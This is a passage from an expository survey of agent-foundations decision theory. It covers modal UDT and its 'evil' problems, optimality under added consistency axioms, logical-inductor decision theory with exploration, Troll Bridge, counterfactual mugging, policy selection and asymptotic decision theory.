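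Not every modal problem is extensional, even though GL lets one replace a formula with a provably equivalent one. That rule applies only when there is a proof that the two agents act alike, while extensionality also covers agents that act alike without PA being able to prove it. Consider a problem that gives the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent acts, □a. One agent always acts (⊤), and another acts if PA is consistent (¬□⊥). PA is consistent, so both act, but only the first gets the good outcome, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If the problem were provably extensional, GL would prove ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is", which is false.

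An extensional problem amounts to a table that lists the outcome of each action. Let cᵢ be the constant agent that takes action i. Exactly one of the sentences P₁(cᵢ), …, Pₙ(cᵢ) is true, and its index, f(i), is the outcome that every agent taking action i will get. The modal agent has only the sentences, not the table, and PA may be unable to prove which of them are true.

### A fair problem that a given theory fails

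The forum user drnickbone found problems that look fair but on which timeless decision theory (TDT), an advanced predecessor of UDT, does worse than ordinary decision theories. In the first problem, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulated agent's, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

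In the second problem there are ten boxes, and the agent may take one. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. The TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which wins 10% of the time. Any other agent can work out that the resulting tie puts the money in box 1. Agents that take the same box get the same payoff whether or not they run TDT, so the problem does not plainly discriminate against TDT agents.

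One commenter objected that these descriptions might not have a solution, since each problem contains a simulation of an agent facing that very problem. In GL, the fixed-point theorem removes this doubt. Fallenstein starts from any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. Let b stand for T's action on the problem under construction, and a for the action of whichever agent is in the slot:

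| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| best | ¬(a ↔ b) |
| second-best | a ↔ b |
| any other | ⊥ |

We find b by putting T itself in the slot, so that b replaces a. The resulting equations have exactly one solution B, as they do for any modal theory and problem, and B consists of sentences without variables. Substituting B for b completes the problem. The action a occurs only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. T always matches B and gets the second-best outcome. Exactly one of the sentences B₁, …, Bₘ is true, and a constant agent that takes any other action gets the best outcome.

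This is T's "evil" problem. The equations are easier to solve than they look. When T is in the slot, a and b coincide, so the second-best outcome provably occurs whatever T does. B is therefore just T's choice in a world where nothing depends on it. For modal UDT with two actions, tried in the order 1, 2, the level calculation from the last section gives:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
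|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT takes action | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The best outcome goes to action | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows what actually happens. Modal UDT takes action 1, and the program "return 2" does better. Modal UDT's action changes from level to level, so PA cannot prove which action it takes here.

The construction works for every T, so no modal decision theory is optimal on every provably extensional problem. Randomising does not help in general. With N boxes, a theory takes its least likely box with probability at most 1/N, and adding boxes makes this probability as small as one likes.

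### Whether the winner only knows more

A commenter replied that these problems rely on a computational trick. To win, the other agent must first work out what the losing agent does, so it has to think for longer, and it is no surprise that it does better. The losing agent could do just as well if someone told it what the winner decides, so the commenter credits the winner's success to extra knowledge rather than greater wisdom.

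The part about thinking for longer does not hold in the modal version. The program "return 2" does no reasoning, although whoever chose it had to know the right number or be lucky. Modal UDT needs another axiom rather than more time to think, because it has a halting oracle and already finds every proof in PA.

The commenter is right about information. If we add the true axiom that T takes action 1, modal UDT can prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and it takes action 2. But it is now a different agent from T, with its own evil problem, on which it again gets the second-best outcome. It cannot prove from its new axioms which action it takes there. If it could, it could also prove that some other action leads to the best outcome, and it would take that action and get the best outcome, which the construction rules out. The commenter's reply supports a weaker standard, on which an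 agent should match its rivals on a problem once it has the relevant facts about that problem, but it does not show that one agent can match every rival on every problem.

Fallenstein points out that the verdict on T also depends on which counterfactual we use. T looks suboptimal on the evil problem if we ask what would happen if a different agent took its place. But if T itself acted differently, the simulated T inside the problem would too, and T would still get the second-best outcome, so by that measure T made no mistake. The results below use the first counterfactual because they compare agents.

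### With the right axiom, modal UDT is optimal

PA can lack a needed fact even when nobody is simulating the agent. Suppose action 1 brings the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 brings it if PA is inconsistent. This problem is extensional, and action 1 is correct. Modal UDT, trying action 1 first, takes action 2:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
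| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | bad | bad | good | bad |

If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first search would succeed and it would take action 1. PA proves this, so it also proves that if the agent takes action 2, then PA is consistent and therefore the outcome is bad. PA doesn't prove that action 1 leads to either outcome. The bad outcome is therefore the best one for which the agent has a proof, so it takes action 2. If the agent searched for proofs in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, it would prove that action 1 leads to the good outcome and take action 1.

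Fallenstein proved that adding an axiom can always fix such failures. For every provably extensional problem P, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get on P if it searches for proofs in PA+φ instead of PA. Kenny Easwaran, Nate Soares and Fallenstein had earlier found a version of this result for proofs of limited length. The modified agent can still be expressed in GL, because PA+φ proves a sentence ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so □(φ → ψ) can replace □ψ throughout the agent's program.

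The axiom φ states the problem's table of outcomes:

P_f(1)(c₁) ∧ P_f(2)(c₂) ∧ … ∧ P_f(m)(cₘ)

This conjunction needs one clause for each of the m actions, but Fallenstein's post prints its upper limit as n, the number of outcomes. With outcomes numbered from best to worst, j\* is the best outcome in the table, which no agent can improve on, and i\* is the first action on the agent's list that leads to j\*. The proof shows that the search stops exactly when it reaches outcome j\* and action i\*.

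It stops there at the latest, because PA+φ proves "if the agent takes i\*, it gets j\*". If the agent takes i\*, it acts like the constant agent for i\*, so by provable extensionality it gets the same outcome, which is j\* by φ.

The search also doesn't stop earlier. Suppose it first succeeded with an earlier pair, action i′ and outcome j′. The agent would then take i′. Since PA is sound and φ is true, the implication the search found would be true, so the agent would get j′. If j′ is better than j\*, this is impossible because no agent can get an outcome better than j\*. If j′ equals j\*, then i′ comes before i\* on the list, which is impossible because i\* is by definition the first action that leads to j\*.

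The theorem has content even though an axiom gives the agent the whole table, because an agent that mishandles proofs about its own actions can know the payoffs and still choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, the payoffs follow directly from the code, yet the naive proof-searching agent takes the 5. Modal UDT uses the table correctly, and on extensional problems it falls short only when its axioms leave out something about the outcomes.

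The theorem shows that for every problem there is an axiom that makes modal UDT optimal on it. But no single axiom works for every problem, because for any true φ, modal UDT in PA+φ is a single modal decision theory and therefore fails its own evil problem.

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, and Fallenstein wrote out a proof. Let T be any modal decision theory and P any provably extensional problem. Suppose φ is true, and PA+φ proves that T takes action i on P and gets outcome j. Then modal UDT in PA+φ gets an outcome at least as good as j. By extensionality, PA+φ can transfer the result from T to any other agent that takes action i, so it proves "if the UDT agent takes i, it gets j". The search therefore stops at that pair or an earlier one, and because PA+φ is sound, the agent actually gets the outcome in the pair where the search stops. One true row of the table, rather than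 the full table, is enough to match a rival that takes the action in that row, and the row for i\* gives the original theorem.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the same sequence of axioms works for every provably extensional problem, provided enough of them are added. Let PA+2 be PA+1 with the further axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Adding n such axioms is equivalent to adding ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. In the level calculation, this sentence is false below level n and true from level n on. The table φ is a sentence without variables, so its value stops changing after finitely many levels, and its final value is true. Once n is large enough, ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ is therefore true at every level, and PA+n proves φ. So for each provably extensional problem there is a number n₀ such that modal UDT in PA+n is optimal for every n ≥ n₀. PA+2 is enough for the evil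 problem of PA-based modal UDT, because the entries in its table of levels are constant from level 2 on.

The number n₀ still depends on the problem, but we can read a sufficient n off the formulas, because a sentence with d nested boxes has settled by level d. An ordinary program can even skip the proofs, calculate the table directly and take the best action, which makes it optimal on every provably extensional modal problem. This doesn't contradict the result about evil problems, because such a program isn't a modal decision theory. It reads the problem's formulas instead of checking what is provable about them, and no modal problem can simulate it the way the evil problem simulates T. However, a problem written as an ordinary program could run this program and reward only agents that act differently.

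### Problems that contain a proof about the agent

In the modal version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction is the formula a itself, as if the predictor ran the agent. If the predictor instead reasons about the agent, the prediction is □a, "PA proves that the agent takes the action". Such a problem is generally not extensional, and the optimality theorem doesn't apply to it.

Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff used two small problems to show that no modal decision theory is optimal on every decision problem. In both, the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2. It gets the good outcome in the first problem exactly when PA proves that it takes action 1, and in the second exactly when PA proves that it takes action 2. The constant agent "always 1" wins the first problem and "always 2" wins the second, but no modal decision theory wins both.

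Suppose a modal theory wins both problems. Then PA proves that it takes action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second, so PA proves that the actions differ. But PA also proves that if PA were inconsistent, the actions would be the same. In that case every sentence would be provable, so every box in the theory's formula would be true in both problems, and the theory depends on its problem only through those boxes. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

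Modal UDT, trying action 1 first, wins the first problem. On the second problem the level calculation gives:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | good | bad | bad |

The agent takes action 2, the action the problem is meant to reward, but still gets the bad outcome. The problem gives the good outcome only for an action that PA can prove the agent takes, and PA can't prove that the agent takes action 2.

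Fallenstein gives another example, a variant of the five-and-ten problem, in which modal UDT is misled about its options. Action 2 always brings the second-best of three outcomes. Action 1 brings the best, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. The constant agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, since PA proves nothing false. Modal UDT takes action 2. In its level calculation, it takes action 1 only at level 0, where everything counts as provable, including the sentence that it does not take action 1. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

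PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, so this proof is not spurious in the earlier sense and the chicken rule gives no protection against it. The rule is part of the cause, since it makes the agent take an action in the hypothetical case where PA proves that it won't, and the agent's proofs about action 1 can cover only that case. The agent also has no warning sign, because it has exactly one provable outcome for each action, whereas in the problem about the consistency of PA it had no proof of any outcome for action 1. The provable outcome for action 1 is the opposite of what a constant agent would get.

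Stronger axioms do not reliably fix this problem. With PA+1 as its proof system, modal UDT takes action 1 if it tries action 1 first, but still takes action 2 if it tries action 2 first. If the predictor also uses PA+1, the agent takes action 2 even when it tries action 1 first.

### Predictors with more axioms than the agent

PA is a weak predictor of agents that search for proofs in PA, because when such a search fails, PA cannot prove that it fails. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests whether a predictor with many more axioms, such as PA+100, would restore good behaviour. It uses an improved agent, *escalating* modal UDT, whose first search uses PA+1, its second PA+2, and so on. Each search can rely on the consistency of the systems used before it, so the agent can prove that its earlier searches failed. The conjecture was that if the predictor has more consistency axioms than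 the agent has searches, it should always predict the agent correctly on simple problems, those that depend only on the agent's action and on what the predictor proves about that action. The agent should then take the action that is best given a correct prediction.

Both halves are false. In each counterexample the agent chooses between α and β, and the payoffs are:

| Problem | Agent takes α, PA+100 proves "the agent takes β" | Agent takes α, PA+100 does not prove it | Agent takes β |
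|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the first problem, the agent starts by looking for a proof that α yields 10. If it found one, it would take α, and PA+100 would have to prove that it takes β. PA+100 is sound, so the agent finds no proof that α yields 10. It also fails to prove that β yields 10 or that α yields 5. In its fourth search, it finds a proof that β yields 5, and it takes β.

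To predict this, PA+100 would have to prove that the agent's first search fails. But if PA+100 were inconsistent, that search would succeed, because PA could prove that PA+100 proves everything, including "the agent takes β", and therefore that α yields 10. PA+100 can't rule this case out, because it can't prove its own consistency. So the agent takes β and PA+100 fails to predict it, although the agent has used nothing stronger than PA+4. By the level calculation, PA+102 would be strong enough to predict the agent in this problem, but the same argument would apply to PA+102 if the problem used it as the predictor.

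The second problem reverses the payoffs for α. A proof that α yields 10 would now have to show that, if the agent takes α, PA+100 does not prove "the agent takes β". The agent's first search cannot find such a proof because it has only one consistency axiom. The next two searches fail as before, and the agent takes β for a payoff of 5, as PA+100 proves it will. An agent that always takes α gets 10, because PA+100 proves nothing false about it and so does not prove that it takes β.

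A commenter on the same post asks whether some theory could win both of LaVictoire and Herreshoff's problems if the predictor used PA+100. The commenter thinks so, and proposes a general rule. Suppose there are N actions and, for each one, a problem that rewards the agent exactly when PA+M proves that it takes that action. Then some decision theory should win all N problems if and only if M ≥ N − 1. The "if" half is wrong for modal decision theories as Fallenstein defines them. At every level up to M, any statement of the form "PA+M proves …" counts as true, so all N problems look the same, with the good outcome in each. A modal theory's action at level M depends only on what is true at lower levels, so it is the same in every problem. But winning a problem requires taking its rewarded action at every level from M on, so a modal theory cannot win two of them, however large M is.

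*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that a predictor might predict modal UDT in every case if it had all true Π₁ sentences as axioms. These are the true sentences of the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically, and they include the consistency of PA+n for every n. No program can list them all, so such a predictor would be uncomputable. Better prediction would also not change the loss in the second problem, because PA+100 already predicts the agent correctly there.

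## Choosing actions with an inductor's probabilities

An agent that acts only on proofs can miss a good action because it finds no proof about that action. An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences could instead compare the expected utility of each action. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, called a *Garrabrant inductor* or logical inductor, that computes and refines such probabilities. The probabilities are the prices in a market where programs called traders bet on sentences, and no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

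### Beliefs about an action the agent never takes

At each step t = 1, 2, 3, … the agent faces a decision problem, takes an action Aₜ and gets a utility Uₜ. It cares only about the current problem, and the inductor learns Aₜ and Uₜ before the next step. Write Pₜ for the inductor's probabilities at step t and Eₜ for the expectations based on them. *Logical inductor decision theory* (LIDT) takes the action a with the highest value of

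Eₜ(Uₜ | Aₜ = a)

This is the evidential rule from the first section, applied to an agent whose own action is a mathematical fact it has not yet worked out.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant applies the rule to the five-and-ten problem, with utility 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10. He constructs an inductor with which the agent keeps taking the 5. Traders can make conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. At every step it bets that the 5 yields 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and that the 10 yields 0 if the agent takes the 10. It has enough money to move both prices to these values, so the agent takes the 5. The bet on the 5 is then correct and the bet on the 10 is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same at the next step.

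Another trader might correctly bet that the 10 yields 1, but its bets are void too, so it never earns the money it would need to move the price. The inductor still meets its definition, because no trader can profit from a false belief about an action the agent never takes. The agent cannot observe the results of actions it does not take, which is Garrabrant's first obstacle.

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who worked on much of this material, commented that proofs would help here, as they do for modal UDT. An inductor that is consistent with propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved must assign an expected utility of 1 to taking the 10. But he pointed out that the example stands in for harder problems, where the agent can't find such a proof and has to generalise from experience.

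Another reader suggested making the market always give each action a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat replied that this would not hurt the wealthy trader, whose bet on the 10 is void unless the agent takes the 10. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

### Exploration

LIDT therefore usually includes *exploration*, where the agent takes an action regardless of its expected utility on a small fraction of steps. The inductor must not be able to predict which steps these are. Otherwise it could assign an expected utility of 1 to taking the 10 on exploration steps and still assign 0 on all others.

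A self-referential sentence is a suitable trigger. Let χₜ be a sentence equivalent to "Pₜ(χₜ) < ε", with, say, ε = 0.01. If the inductor regularly gave χₜ a probability below 0.01, χₜ would be true each time, and a trader could keep paying less than a cent for contracts worth a dollar. If the probability were regularly above 0.01, χₜ would be false each time, and a trader could profit by selling the contracts. The probability therefore settles very close to 0.01, sometimes just below and sometimes just above. The sentence is true on about 1% of steps, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant's version uses the agent's action as the sentence, so the agent takes the 10 whenever Pₜ(Aₜ = 10) < ε.

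In the five-and-ten problem, the wealthy trader now loses its bet on the 10 each time the agent explores, until the trader can no longer control the price. The agent then learns what the 10 is worth and takes it on all but a fraction ε of steps.

Exploration is dangerous because one bad action can be a disaster, and an agent that makes many decisions will eventually take it. According to a comment under *What Would I Do?*, an inductor has to actually fail sometimes to avoid spurious counterfactuals. People often avoid such failures because they assume that the world is regular. For example, nobody needs to dive into a sewer to learn that there is no reward for it. But an agent that assumes only that its environment is computable cannot rule out the reward.

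Exploring less often reduces these losses but makes the estimates less reliable. *Musings on Exploration* explains that calculating a conditional probability requires dividing by the probability of the condition, which magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 when the condition has probability 0.01, and 1 when it has probability 0.001.

Garrabrant considers another drawback of exploration more serious. An agent that explores may take an action either because it expects the most from that action or because the trigger fired. It uses what happened in the second case to estimate what would happen in the first. The estimate is wrong if the environment responds differently to the two cases, which can happen whenever someone is trying to predict the agent.

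### A predictor with less computing power

*Agent Simulates Predictor* (ASP) is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. For agents that search for proofs, the predictor makes up for this with stronger axioms, so it can prove what the agent will do even though the agent can simulate it. Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, notes that an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger axioms, so that only computing time matters here. The predictor can then simply be an earlier stage of the same inductor, g(t) < t:

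Uₜ = 1,000,000 · P_g(t)(Aₜ = 1) + 1,000 · [Aₜ = 2]

The last bracket is 1 if the agent takes action 2 and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes action 1 becomes easy to predict, and its payoff approaches 1,000,000.

Suppose LIDT starts out taking action 1 on 99% of steps and action 2 on the exploration steps. The predictor learns this frequency, but it cannot tell which steps are exploration steps, so it gives action 1 a probability of about 0.99 every time. The first row of the table shows what the agent then observes:

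| Agent's usual behaviour | Predictor's probability of action 1 | Payoff for action 1 | Payoff for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| action 1 on 99% of steps | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| each action on half of steps | 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| action 2 on 99% of steps | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Action 2 looks better by 1,000 in every row, so the agent takes it more often, and the predictor lowers its probability for action 1. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes, LIDT ends up with about a thousand dollars per step and doesn't get the million. With ε = 0.01 it gets another 10,000, because the predictor still expects some exploration. The agent never learns to avoid the loss, because it only compares actions within a row, and the loss comes from moving to lower rows as the predictor's probability for action 1 falls.

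The causal argument for two-boxing supports action 2. By step t the agent can compute the predictor's probability for itself, so the part of the payoff that depends on that probability is already fixed, and action 2 adds 1,000 to it. But LIDT was supposed to be an evidential agent, and it one-boxes when the predictor is strong enough to foresee exploration, because it then loses the million whenever it explores action 2 and so learns to take action 1. Whether LIDT one-boxes or two-boxes therefore depends on how well the predictor can guess a pseudorandom sentence that was only included to help the agent learn.

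The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and tries to copy its move. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent fails to predict this and cooperates, so defecting gives the agent higher utility. The agent learns to defect and the opponent learns to expect it, but the agent never learns that the opponent's move depends on its own. FairBot, by contrast, cooperates with a differently written copy of itself without exploring.

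Asymptotic decision theory avoids the failure on ASP by testing whole strategies, such as "always take action 1", in a model of the problem.

### Troll Bridge

An environment can also respond to exploration directly. In Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it while the agent's exploration sentence is true. *Musings on Exploration* sets the utilities at 0.5 for staying, 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for an explosion. Crossing is the right choice, since the troll would blow up the bridge on only about a fraction ε of steps if a program always crossed.

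If the agent starts out believing that crossing is dangerous, it crosses only when it explores. The bridge blows up each time, so exploration reinforces the mistaken belief.

An optimistic agent will also stop crossing, according to an argument sketched by abramdemski, who credits the idea mainly to Eisenstat. The agent would otherwise seem safe, since it crosses by choice, arrives safely and learns that the bridge holds. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses at step t, its utility is 0".

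1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of C by step t, and the agent crosses at step t.
2. Given the proof, the agent expects 0 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so it would not cross by choice.
3. It must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is 0.
4. So if C is provable, C is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem C is provable.

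Once the inductor finds this proof, the agent stops crossing the bridge except when it explores, even if it has crossed safely for thousands of steps. C is then true, and further exploration confirms it. Making the explosion less harmful doesn't change this. If the explosion left the agent with a utility of 0.499, the same argument would prove that crossing yields 0.499, and the agent would still not cross.

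The argument resembles the spurious proof that leads a naive agent to take the five-dollar bill. The chicken rule blocks that proof. Exploration is the probabilistic form of the rule, but the troll punishes exactly the crossings that exploration causes.

This is a sketch that Abram Demski had not checked in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment because the steps hold only for sufficiently large t. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. Demski replied that a proof would ruin this trader at once if the inductor gives probability 1 to a sentence as soon as someone proves it. He conceded that even a short delay in assigning that probability might block the argument.

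### When the agent has already done the calculation

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns agents that know too much. It comes from Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, which *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes as follows. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ · $100 − ½ · $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that updates on seeing heads can only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses.

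An updateless agent pays because it evaluates its options with the probabilities it had before the flip. A variant replaces the coin with a distant digit of π that the agent doesn't know when it first hears the rules, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. By the time Omega asks for the $10, the agent has computed the digit and found it even. LIDT gives an odd digit a probability close to zero, so it expects no benefit from paying and refuses. To be updateless, it would have to go back to its probabilities from before the calculation. An agent that conditions a prior on observations could do this, but an inductor doesn't form its beliefs that way, so it has no such prior to return to.

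Garrabrant's formal version replaces the digit with a random bit that the agent knows and a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent takes 5 or 10 and receives that amount. If the bit is 1, it also gets 100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the 5 if the bit were 0. Leaving out a scaling factor and assuming accurate predictions, the payoffs are:

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
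|---|---|---|---|
| always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| take 5 if the bit is 0, 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

LIDT always takes the 10. When the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0, and when the bit is 0, it gains nothing from being predicted to take the 5. This failure is separate from the trouble with exploration, because the predictor can foresee exploration steps. If the agent didn't know the bit either, it would learn to take the 5. (Garrabrant's post prints 10 at this point, but its payoffs imply 5.)

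Garrabrant thinks situations like this are common. Someone who may later have to keep a secret benefits from giving the same answers when they have nothing to hide, even if this puts them at some disadvantage, and much of poker depends on this. An agent that expects to take the 10 whatever the bit is would also want to commit in advance to taking the 5. It would therefore prefer to replace its own decision theory, which Garrabrant regards as a bad sign for any theory.

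### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues study when updateless agents do not want to change in this way. They consider two versions of updateless decision theory. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an action for every possible observation, by its expected utility under the prior. UDT 1.0 uses the same prior but chooses the response to each observation separately.

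The result is almost immediate for UDT 1.1. If utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way, then any policy that includes a self-modification has the same expected utility as one in which the agent directly does what the modification would have made it do. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers the self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one huge calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust.

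UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately and may not coordinate them. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. Each time, it knows whether this is the first or second press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes at each press that it will probably press red at the other, red is the better choice both times. The agent then gets only $5, so it would have reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

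Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that each action of a better policy also looks at least as good on its own. They then prove a theorem that doesn't require the agent to know what it will do later, only that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule. The theorem still needs some assumptions about coordination, and each self-modification may change the response to only one observation. The agent must also value "whatever my rule selects" at least as highly as the best specific action it could name. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent with limited computing power usually doesn't know this, so the theorem does not yet cover the agents for which Garrabrant posed the problem.

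### Choosing a policy early

All three results start from a prior. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes *policy selection*, which replaces the prior with an early stage of the inductor. The agent first runs the inductor for only f(t) steps, where f(t) is much smaller than t, for example log t. It uses these early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the later probabilities Pₜ as input and returns an action. Then it runs the inductor up to step t and takes the action the policy returns. The agent can still use what the inductor has learned by step t, but the early probabilities determine how it uses that information.

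With m = f(t), the agent chooses the policy p with the highest value of

E_m(Uₓ | f(x) = m and the policy at step x is p)

The step x is left unspecified because t may be too large for the early market to have any sentences about it. The agent also explores, now by trying random policies at steps the early market cannot predict. The set of candidate policies grows over time so that it eventually includes good ones, but it must grow slowly. With too many policies, the one that looks best would usually be one the market had overvalued. If the set grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting against the apparent winners as a group, which corrects the prices.

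*Predictable Exploration* also has the agent explore from an early stage. Such exploration looks random to the early market, but others who have had more time can foresee it. In ASP, if the policy stage comes before the predictor, so that f(t) < g(t) < t, the predictor can work out which policy the agent is trying. The payoff is then about 1,000 for "always take action 2" and about 1,000,000 for "always take action 1". The early market therefore learns that action 1 is better by about 999,000, whereas under LIDT it appeared 1,000 worse. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever its probability for action 1 is at least 95%, the best policy is to take action 1 just often enough to meet the threshold and collect the extra 1,000 on the remaining steps.

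Policy selection also gives the right answer in counterfactual mugging on a digit of π, as long as the early market cannot compute the digit. The market's probabilities for odd and even are then equal, so paying has an expected value of $45, and the agent chooses a policy of paying, which it follows even if it later knows that the digit is even. The agent also refuses to pay in the blackmail problem from the first section, because no policy changes the probability of the scandal. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, abramdemski offers only a guess, which is to cooperate slightly more often than one expects the opponent to. Two agents with this policy would push each other towards full cooperation, but each could gain by cooperating slightly less.

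In these problems, the early market provides a function from the agent's choice to an expected result, which the Newcomb program U() lacked. It can do this because its probabilities don't yet reflect what the agent will do or what the predictor has computed. But each early stage gives a different function, and abramdemski sees no reason to call any of them the correct one.

### How early is early enough?

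The method depends on f, and abramdemski calls it a "dirty trick" because nothing in the theory determines f. If f grows too fast, the early market's prices already reflect the digit of π and the agent refuses to pay. If it grows too slowly, the early market chooses policies before its probabilities are sensible. With f(t) = log₂ t, the early market is only at step 20 when the later stage passes step one million. Any f that grows without bound eventually gets past the chaotic stages, but the guarantees are asymptotic and put no limit on how long this takes. No choice of f helps with Troll Bridge, because the early market eventually finds the Löbian proof if f keeps growing.

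In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding then how to handle them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed adding a layer, so that stage f(f(t)) determines how stage f(t) is used, which determines how stage t is used. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on this problem, replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but also make decisions depend more on a very early stage, when the inductor reasons poorly. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because solving it would require already knowing which information to use and which to ignore.

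Demski and colleagues study the question with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips before the one that counts. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same practice flips, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, where a possible loss of $10 balances a possible gain of $100. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. So the agent should update on exactly the information that Omega holds fixed.

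Applied to computations, this would give a standard for the early stage, but no choice of f meets it in general. A cut-off at f(t) separates facts by how long they take to compute, and a predictor may well hold fixed a fact that is hard to compute and vary one that is easy. An agent could meet the standard by having a prior over everything it might compute and treating each calculation as an observation. Demski and colleagues explain that an inductor does not provide such a prior. After thinking for longer, the agent has a new set of probabilities, so the "observation" is the entire list of them, and a sentence stating this list is far longer than any sentence to which the inductor has so far given a probability. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its beliefs to such long sentences, so that its changes of mind become ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture,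 without proof, that with some further conditions this would make UDT 1.0 possible for agents that are uncertain about their own computations.

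## Asymptotic decision theory

Policy selection gets a function from choices to results by going back to an early stage of the inductor. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) instead starts with a list of such functions, each a candidate model of the decision problem. The agent learns from its payoffs which models to trust, chooses one, and imitates the strategy that does best in it.

### Two versions of the theory

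According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), the institute began applying inductors to decision problems in 2016. LIDT with exploration came first, very soon after inductors, and ADT followed late in the year. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* originally reversed this order, but a commenter who had helped invent ADT corrected it. The archive of the forum LessWrong (2016) lists a link to "Asymptotic Decision Theory", which the user gallabytes posted on 15 October. The paper also appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

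The write-up followed in 2018 and changed the theory considerably. It and the comments under it describe the differences:

| | 2016 paper | 2018 write-up |
|---|---|---|
| An agent outputs | a probability distribution over actions | one action, which may be to consult a random number generator in the environment |
| Strategies available for imitation | each must converge to a single distribution | any computable strategy |
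| Models of the problem | continuous: agents that act almost alike get almost the same utility | continuity not required |
| Choice between strategies | a smoothed maximum, which mixes strategies of equal value | the strategy with the highest expected utility |
| Role of the limit | the optimality claim concerns the limit as a fixed parameter ε tends to 0 | a tolerance δₜ tends to 0 while the agent runs |

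The 2016 conditions excluded most games. Even predicting a given sequence of bits was excluded, because the correct action keeps changing and so a good strategy never converges. The 2018 version also criticises letting agents output distributions, since this assumes that an agent can randomise perfectly. A real random number generator is part of the environment and may be correlated with other things in it.

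### Imitating a strategy in a chosen model

An *embedder* is a function that takes an agent, or the action it chooses, and returns the utility it would get. It plays the role that the environment function μ plays in the Cartesian setting. The Newcomb program U() from the first section has at least two embedders. One replaces both calls to A() with the given agent. The other replaces only the call that makes the choice and leaves the original agent in the prediction. These are the two ways of crossing out A() that led to one-boxing and two-boxing, respectively.

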